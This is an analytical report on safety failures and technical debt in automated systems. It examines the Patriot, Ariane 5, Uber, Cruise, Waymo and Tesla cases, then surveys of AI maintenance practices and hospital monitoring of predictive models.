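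Crews could have avoided the problem without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 20% and left less than five minutes a day without cover. The missing instruction to restart clearly meets the test for technical debt, since officials had everything they needed to write it before the attack.

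The Israelis found the fault because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. That fear was understandable in a war, but the decision left the army dependent on an ally's data to learn how its own equipment was performing.

The investigation explains why the battery did not engage the missile. It is less certain that a correct clock would have saved the 28 soldiers who died. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

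### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

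One routine in this software aligned the unit before launch and produced nothing useful after liftoff, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers on earlier rockets had wanted this more than ten years before, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it quickly instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for realignment. Launch crews used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its countdown was different, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumes that engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

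The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value had peaked at a hypothetical 10,000 on Ariane 4, a fivefold increase would bring it to 50,000, too large for a 16-bit integer. On the real flight, the conversion failed 36.7 seconds after the start of the sequence.

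The engineers had checked the code for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their reasoning about horizontal velocity held for Ariane 4, which never had such a failure. But the board found no evidence that anyone had tested that reasoning against flight data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

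The rocket carried a second unit in case the first one failed. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, so each unit was to shut down after any error and let the other take over. If each unit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, both will fail once in a million flights. But these two ran identical software and measured the same flight, so the second unit added no protection against a design error they shared. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

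The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

A realistic test would have exposed the problem. The project originally planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins because it considered the units already qualified and connecting them would have made the simulation less precise. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

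The cancelled test helps to distinguish technical debt from problems recognized only in hindsight, because the planners had named the task years before the launch. However, they had wanted it as a general check, and nobody had voiced a suspicion about the alignment routine.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph.

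| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
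| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It predicted an object's path from those positions and from a typical goal for the object's class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. An object newly classed as unknown had neither earlier positions nor a goal, so the system treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept losing the positions that would have shown this.

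The automated driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system assigned no goal to people away from crossings, and could predict that they would cross only if it had continuously recognized them as pedestrians.

The system recognized the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then did not brake for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the strongest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

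The following rough estimates are based on the recorded speeds and ignore delays in the brakes. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's braking limits, so a correct prediction could still have prevented the collision. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop. Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

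The fallback was a human operator, who was looking down at her phone. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and supervision, and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber made this cut without repairing the software that depended on the operators.

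Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities, so that both systems could run together. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on. According to the NTSB, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at a much lower speed in the other three. The conflict counts as technical debt because Uber could have resolved it before the crash.

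Little else about the case fits the idea of a legacy system. The software was experimental and current, and technicians had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash. The car was inside its operational design domain, since it was on a mapped route within its speed limit and Uber's restrictions allowed night driving. People crossing the road away from a crossing were an ordinary event long before 2018, but the system's designers had provided for it badly.

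### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

A driverless taxi encountered a much rarer event in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the road while crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of the taxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

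Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. It published a redacted version of Exponent's review alongside a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Both are limited as evidence, because Exponent did not examine Cruise's wider safety systems or culture, and the law firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

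Exponent traced the second movement to an error in how the software classified the collision. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the position its sensors had tracked just before impact. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

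Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. If the software had identified the impact correctly, or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still. Instead it paused for about a twentieth of a second and drove on at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the trapped pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, which the software detected as a fault in the car's movement. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

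The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the kind of fallback that guidance for automated vehicles recommends. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the term is misleading because it describes a stable stop that need not carry the least risk. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape with another car, but not when a person may be underneath. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected only when it was already pulling over.

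Koopman and Exponent disagree more about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But it also calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had requested braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, instead of at 0.25 seconds. Koopman points out that companies promote automated cars partly for their fast reactions, so a human driver's reaction time is a lenient standard. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its software had also predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would cross the taxi's own path.

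Nobody seriously disputes that the car should have stayed where it stopped. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

The case is a poor example of neglected maintenance. The car was built in February 2023 and had driven about 5,000 miles. Technicians had cleaned its sensors and checked a camera's calibration that morning, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense. The software did what its designers had specified. The wrong map label might count as technical debt, but only if someone could have been expected to find it. The published review does not establish when or how the error arose. Koopman regards such errors as inevitable and thinks the car's design should have tolerated them.

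Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all 950 copies of the software had the defect. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Like the two units on Ariane 5, every car in the fleet would have failed in the same way in the same situation.

### Old weaknesses, borrowed assumptions and new systems

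| Case | Assumption that failed | What had changed | Sign of trouble or relevant plan beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Batteries run for a few hours | They ran for days, against faster missiles | Israeli data, two weeks earlier |
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity stays within a safe range | New rocket and trajectory | Full test planned, then dropped in 1992 |
| Tempe | An operator will catch what the software misses | One operator instead of two | Concern about false alarms |
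| Cruise | Tracking before impact shows where the person is | Little, apart from a rare sequence of events | None in the published review |

The Patriot is the clearest case of a known weakness left unrepaired. Someone had measured the error and an easy precaution existed, but users did not receive a usable warning. Uber also knew that its software raised false alarms and could not handle every emergency, but it had chosen to rely on an operator while it developed the system. Because the choice was deliberate, it would count as debt even under Simon and colleagues' narrow definition. The operator was a much weaker safeguard than the company supposed.

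In both the Patriot and Ariane 5, people carried an assumption into a setting where it no longer held. A long record of success did not help in either case because it came from the old setting. On Ariane 5, engineers were also more reluctant to remove code the rocket did not need because of that record. Checking that code against the new trajectory would have been a single, well-defined task, much like testing a hospital's alarm on a new laboratory's results.

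The term "legacy" fits the two cars poorly. Neither had spent years in service as conditions changed, and the events they failed to handle could have happened on their first day of use. Both were mainly weak from the start, though the conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's braking, and possibly Cruise's map, involved work left undone.

The cars resemble the older systems in a way that matters for AI. In each car, the software misinterpreted what the sensors had detected, as any learned system sometimes will. Human-designed rules then made the error dangerous: discard the tracking history, wait one second, pull over after a side impact. An operator who only retrained the recognition model might leave such rules in place for years.

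These cases support a narrower claim than the one at issue. The Patriot failure shows that postponed work can turn a change in use into a disaster, and the Ariane 5 failure shows that an assumption nobody rechecked can do the same. None of the four investigations compares a neglected system with a well-maintained one under the same conditions. The closest comparison is between the Israeli crews, who recorded their batteries' performance and found the fault, and the American crews, who did not. Skeel's account also counts against blaming neglect, because the Patriot's clock error became serious only after programmers had tried to improve the software.

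### Hindsight and selection

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was. The Ariane board acknowledged this, writing that reviews in a programme of that size deal with "literally thousands of problems" and that errors like this one are hard to find. An engineer in 1995 would have seen the three unprotected variables as one item among those thousands, with a plausible argument for leaving them unprotected.

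Hindsight can also make a repair look better than it is. Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber's developers had studied the crash before they finished that version, so the result is a little like a model's score on its own training data. It indicates that they fixed this failure but gives much less information about future failures.

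The opposite mistake is to describe an accident in so much detail that nobody could have predicted it. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Designers could foresee that a person might be under the car after a collision, and plan for that, even though it would be unreasonable to expect them to foresee a hit-and-run driver throwing someone into the next lane at that angle.

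Checking the dates of the evidence is the best protection against both mistakes. The Israeli data and the 1992 decision predate the accidents. By this standard, the evidence of neglect is strong for the Patriot, fairly strong for Ariane 5, mixed for Tempe and weak for Cruise.

Selection bias is harder to correct. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. In one of the others, the car struck a bent post that was leaning into its lane from a cycle path, an example of a road that had changed. That crash did not lead to a major federal report, because nobody died. Major investigations cover rare disasters, so anyone who learns about automated driving only from them will miss ordinary failures like this one.

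Accident reports are also weak evidence of how often neglect leads to harm. Suppose that nine in ten complex systems have at least one overdue check, whether or not they fail. If neglect played no part in four randomly chosen accidents, all four systems would still have an overdue check about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%). Finding one after every accident would therefore be weak evidence that neglect caused them. A researcher would also need to know how many systems with the same overdue work had no accident, such as Patriot batteries that crews happened to restart every day.

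A clean record is equally hard to interpret. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco crash, the first in which one injured a pedestrian. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that the unrepaired software would have a comparable crash, serious enough to risk badly hurting someone, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet has a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash in five million miles, so most companies with the same flaw would have driven that far without learning about it. Recall records, such as those for Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, can reveal some of these flaws because they also cover defects that have not yet hurt anyone.

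## Recalls and permit orders: driverless taxis and driver assistance

When a manufacturer decides that a vehicle or its equipment has a safety defect, it reports the defect to NHTSA. For driverless taxis, these reports are dated, first-hand accounts of software failing on public roads. The company responsible for the software writes them, and they are much shorter than accident investigations.

### What a recall filing contains

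Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driverless taxis that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, filed the report in June and amended it on 2 July. The four-page form gives the equipment, the number of vehicles, the defect and its risk, a chronology of the events and meetings that led to the recall, and the remedy and its schedule.

Waymo left the cause field blank, but its defect description and chronology explain part of what went wrong. The form has no field for how far the vehicles drove or how often they handled the same situation correctly, so readers cannot convert the number of failures into a failure rate.

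Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. As in Cruise's recall, the flaw was in software that all the cars shared.

Software recalls seldom require taking a car to a garage. Waymo owns its taxis and sends them new software. Such recalls typically require only a brief pause in service while the company sends an update wirelessly (Barmann, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, 2026). People still misunderstand the word "recall". ABC7 Los Angeles corrected *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which had first reported that Waymo was taking almost 4,000 cars off the road.

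The date of a recall is also a poor guide to when the cars were unsafe. In May 2025, Waymo recalled software on 1,212 vehicles, but only versions older than a November 2024 release (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). In other cases, a company files a recall before it has a repair and restricts where its cars may drive in the meantime.

The number of recalls is not a good measure of safety, because a company that carefully reviews its cars' errors and reports them promptly will file more recalls than one that does not look for errors.

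### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after driving on California's highways for years. Five months later, its cars started driving into closed lanes, and they were still doing so in November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
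|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases of cars passing ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway restrictions, then a recall and a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Software update on 6 November |
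| 9 November | Three cars entered closed freeway lanes | California's freeway restriction, a national pause and another recall |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before its cars arrived. In the Bay Area, the cars had to interpret cones on the road. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge.

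Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or because it did not recognize the construction zone. Better perception would address the failure to recognize the zone, but a car that recognizes the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else needs a different rule for choosing between hazards. Both faults may have played a part, and the filing does not specify how much each contributed.

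On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could drive on freeways without a human operator. In the 17 June version of the filing, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures, and promised details later. According to the amended version, the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car if it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and made more help from remote staff available.

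Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished the installation by 29 June. The filing does not describe how the company tested the remedy before freeway driving resumed.

The autumn incidents led to a further recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight of them between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. They appear to be the three that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported in a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame.

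A day after that incident, according to Rivers, another Waymo car tried to pass police officers running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Until then, it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

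Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with the newer sixth-generation system, so new hardware alone would not have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a repair. In the meantime, the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

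The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would normally remember that an officer was in charge even after briefly losing sight of them. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

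### Floodwater, dark signals and smoke

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not necessarily stopping for such water on faster roads, which could lead to loss of control.

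On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. This in effect narrowed the system's operational design domain. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, it had no final repair, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one. The restrictions were a sensible stopgap, but they depended on Waymo predicting where the water would be. A burst water main on a dry day could put a car with the same software in the same situation.

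During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars had the opposite problem and stopped when they needed to keep moving. Some halted at intersections, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo took its cars off the road because they had difficulty operating without working traffic signals. Stopping can be a reasonable fallback for one car at one broken signal, but when a whole district loses power, many cars may stop at once and block the streets, including for emergency vehicles.

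Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, recalled all its vehicles in July 2026 after one incident. On 20 June, one of them drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed out, guided by a Zoox employee. According to the recall report, which Barmann quotes, the software could fail to detect heavy smoke, and nobody had put cones around the scene. Most drivers would treat thick smoke as a reason to stop even without cones.

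Fires, floods and power cuts are rare on any particular street, but they are not new. *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (Campbell, 2026) notes that NHTSA had recently called on driverless car companies to improve their response to emergencies. Designers could have predicted that their cars would eventually encounter a fire, though not in which garage or on which street. That does not show that anyone had postponed a specific piece of work, so none of these cases establishes technical debt.

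### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system, so a person in the car has to supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA is investigating crashes that happened in poor visibility while the system was on. The case, EA26002, is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the US news site Electrek, describes the investigation's scope in July 2026.

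The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. In each crash, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. These are ordinary driving conditions, but Tesla had changed the equipment. In May 2021 it announced that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars and relying on cameras alone. Radar can detect objects through fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

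A central question in the case is whether Tesla knew the risk. In July NHTSA sent the company 24 requests for information, including one about an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". The agency asked for related messages, technical documents, test records and data. Earlier reports said Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that the chief executive, Elon Musk, had overruled them. If the records confirm this, Tesla accepted a known weakness in exchange for a simpler system, but the document's title alone is not enough to establish that.

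Musk has argued that more sensors can make a car less safe, because when a camera and a radar disagree, the software must choose between them and may choose wrongly. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes him criticising Waymo's combination of lidar, radar and 29 cameras for "sensor contention". In a private message, he acknowledged that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was then available. Such radars have since become common, which weakens that defence for newer cars but not necessarily for the decision in 2021.

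Waymo's record does not settle the argument. Its cars had all three kinds of sensor and still drove into closed lanes, but for reasons that have little to do with glare or fog. A more useful test would compare crash rates in poor visibility between otherwise similar cars with and without radar. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot be turned into such a rate without knowing how far people drove in poor visibility with the system on.

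NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the warning that drivers see when the system's performance declines. Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The driver is the fallback, and a driver who has been relying on the system may need a strong signal to take over. The Uber crash in Tempe had already shown that an inattentive person can be a weak safeguard.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer or face a fine of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. If NHTSA seeks a recall, the remedy will be harder to choose than it was for Waymo. A software update could switch the system off in fog or make the warning more prominent, but it cannot add radar to cars that lack it.

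### Comparisons with human drivers

Rivers cites a September 2026 figure from Waymo, which says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to make such comparisons informative about common kinds of crash. According to the California State Assembly, they drove 61.5 million miles in California alone between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

This is a serious argument in Waymo's favour, because a person choosing between a Waymo car and a human driver needs to know the overall risk. But an average can hide a weakness in uncommon conditions. To take invented numbers, suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed lane, and that Waymo's cars have five over the same distance, three of them in closed lanes. Waymo then has 95% fewer serious crashes overall, but three times as many in closed lanes.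 The company's claim and the California DMV's concern could therefore both be correct.

The comparison also depends on where and when the cars drive. Waymo can keep its cars out of areas at risk of flooding and has now withdrawn them from freeways, while people still drive in these places, sometimes during storms. Unless the benchmark covers similar places, times and weather, part of any difference in crash rates will come from these differences in driving conditions. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, but matching location or road type would not necessarily account for all of these conditions.

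Crash rates also leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents behind its November recall, so those incidents would not worsen its crash statistics. The absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but 11 incidents are too few to rule out a high risk. Even if each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, all 11 would have ended without one about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). This calculation treats the incidents as independent, but some cars entered together, which makes the evidence weaker. Construction workers on foot, the people most at risk, also had reason to believe that the lane was closed to traffic.

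Raw crash counts are no better as evidence against the technology. The same Assembly figures include 927 crashes that driverless car companies reported in 12 months. That total combines several companies and cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers without the severity and cause of each crash and the distance driven. The federal investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 may find a serious defect without disproving the company's average safety record.

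### Incomplete repair or rare events?

One interpretation of Waymo's record is that it repeatedly failed to fix a known weakness. The closed-lane incidents continued after its measures in April, its recall in June and its update on 6 November. Wilkins quotes an official description of the later problem, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which resembles part of the June defect.

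School buses provide a second example. In December 2025, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off or the bus had retracted its stop arm. All the affected cars had already received new software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended". In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

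The more favourable interpretation is that driving involves very many unusual situations, and that a large fleet finds them quickly and lets a company fix them in every car at once. Hogan argues that driving depends on informal social behaviour as well as rules, and expects companies to encounter and solve such problems one at a time. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a car meets a particular situation once in ten years, a fleet of 4,488 cars will meet it about 449 times a year, or more than once a day. A single human driver might never learn from it, whereas Waymo can change every car within two weeks, as it did in June.

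A large fleet also multiplies mistakes, because if one car misreads a set of cones, the next car with the same software may misread them too. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. The number of cars involved therefore overstates how many separate situations the software failed to handle, but it also shows how quickly one weakness can endanger many cars.

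The number of closures the cars handled correctly would help distinguish between the two interpretations. Suppose they encountered 20,000 freeway closures in the spring and entered 13, about one in 1,500. If they encountered 100,000 in the autumn and entered 11, the rate fell roughly sixfold, to about one in 9,100. If they again encountered 20,000, the rate barely changed. Waymo could calculate the real figures from its records, but it does not have to include them in a recall filing.

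On the available evidence, incomplete repair better explains why cars entered closed lanes, even if the rate fell. Road closures are a routine part of freeway driving, and three cars entered one within days of an update meant to keep them away. The school-bus case also suggests incomplete repair, though NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. The Zoox recall fits the favourable interpretation better, since the company acted on a single incident that injured nobody. Waymo also responded quickly to the flood, but restricting the cars postponed the harder problem of teaching them when to stop.

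The clearest weakness shown in Waymo's filings is in verifying that a repair works before relying on it. An incomplete repair is different from neglected maintenance, and Waymo was updating its software frequently. Its filings do not identify a task that it had knowingly postponed. Before Waymo resumes driverless operation on California's freeways, it must now show the state that its cars can cope safely with roadworks, emergencies and similarly difficult conditions. Waymo may continue testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

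## Surveys and counts: how common neglected maintenance is

Individual accidents and recalls can show that neglect is dangerous, but not how common it is. To estimate that, researchers have counted the types of technical debt described in published papers, surveyed engineers and hospitals, and tallied medical device recalls. The most direct figure is from 2024, when about 58% of US hospitals with predictive models reported monitoring them after installation. None of these sources measures how often a neglected system injures someone.

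### Debts in published papers

Tukur and colleagues searched four databases for papers on debt in AI systems from 2015 to 2025. They found 1,236 different papers and kept 60. Two team members read the 60 papers separately and labelled recurring problems, which the team then merged into 31 types of debt. The team linked these types to 6 safety hazards and 12 security weaknesses.

Data debt appears in 27 of the 60 papers. It includes missing values, biased samples and untracked format changes. In one example, a bank renames fields in its transaction records, and its fraud detector misreads the new entries and raises many false alarms. Nine papers discuss "pipeline jungles", data-preparation code that has grown piece by piece until nobody can follow it. Two discuss the inconsistent use of machine learning libraries.

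These counts show how much attention researchers give each type of debt. The harm each type does depends on how many systems have it and how often it leads to a harmful failure. Suppose that, among 1,000 systems, 500 have data debt, which causes a harmful failure in 1% of them each year, and 50 mix incompatible libraries, which causes one in 20% of them. Data debt would then cause 5 harmful failures a year and incompatible libraries would cause 10, although far more papers mention data debt.

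The choice of papers affects the counts too. A paper qualified only if it explicitly discussed technical debt, and most of the 60 appeared in software engineering journals and conferences. A medical study of an alarm that failed after the record system changed would not qualify unless it discussed technical debt. Researchers also pick up problems from one another's papers, so a problem that Sculley and colleagues named in 2015 has had ten years to accumulate mentions.

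An earlier review, *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021), ranks infrastructure debt first, mentioned in 12 of 21 studies. Architectural, code and test debt follow with 8 each. The ranking leaves out data debt because it covers only the types already established for ordinary software, so the two reviews' findings do not really conflict on which debt is most common.

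Some researchers instead count the shortcuts that developers admit to in code comments. Simon and colleagues cite research on seven deep-learning frameworks, the software that engineers use to build and train models. Inefficient algorithms made up 5.6% to 20.7% of the admitted debt. Simon and colleagues note that researchers often confuse this type of debt with others, such as model or data debt. The percentage also depends on which shortcuts developers admit to, since admitting more of the other kinds lowers the share due to algorithms.

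### What engineers report

For *Technical Debt in AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues surveyed 53 people who build or maintain AI systems. Participants first rated their own skills and had to answer a technical question about preparing training data. They then read short scenarios about problems in code or architecture, and reported how often they encountered each problem, how serious it was, what it affected and how they dealt with it.

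The engineers surveyed considered the problems uncommon but serious, and found and fixed them mostly by hand. Recupito and colleagues suspect that engineers underestimate how common the problems are because they lack tools to detect them automatically. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the answers whether the problems are rare or just rarely noticed. The sample is also small. Even in a random sample of 53, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

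The scenarios covered nine problems, which the researchers selected from 77 in earlier papers, keeping only problems of code and architecture that they could define clearly. The nine include undeclared consumers and correction cascades, but not a deployed model that nobody has rechecked. The survey is therefore better evidence about poorly structured software than about ageing models.

Newer surveys do not necessarily fill this gap. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) covers debt in code that people write with AI tools. Participants rated ten kinds of debt, ticked problems they had seen, such as duplicated code and conflicting dependencies, and could describe cases in which AI tools had helped them reduce debt. Code written this way may well end up in hospitals and cars, but the questions are about how people write it, not how they maintain a model once it is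 in use.

### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, and since 2023 it has asked about predictive models. A team led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota analyzed the 2023 answers, as summarized in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). Of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

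Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) added the 2024 answers in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals that used models, the share that had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and the share that had evaluated most or all of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after installation. About three quarters of the hospitals in the sample used such models, so roughly 31% of all hospitals (0.75 × 0.42) used them without reporting such monitoring.

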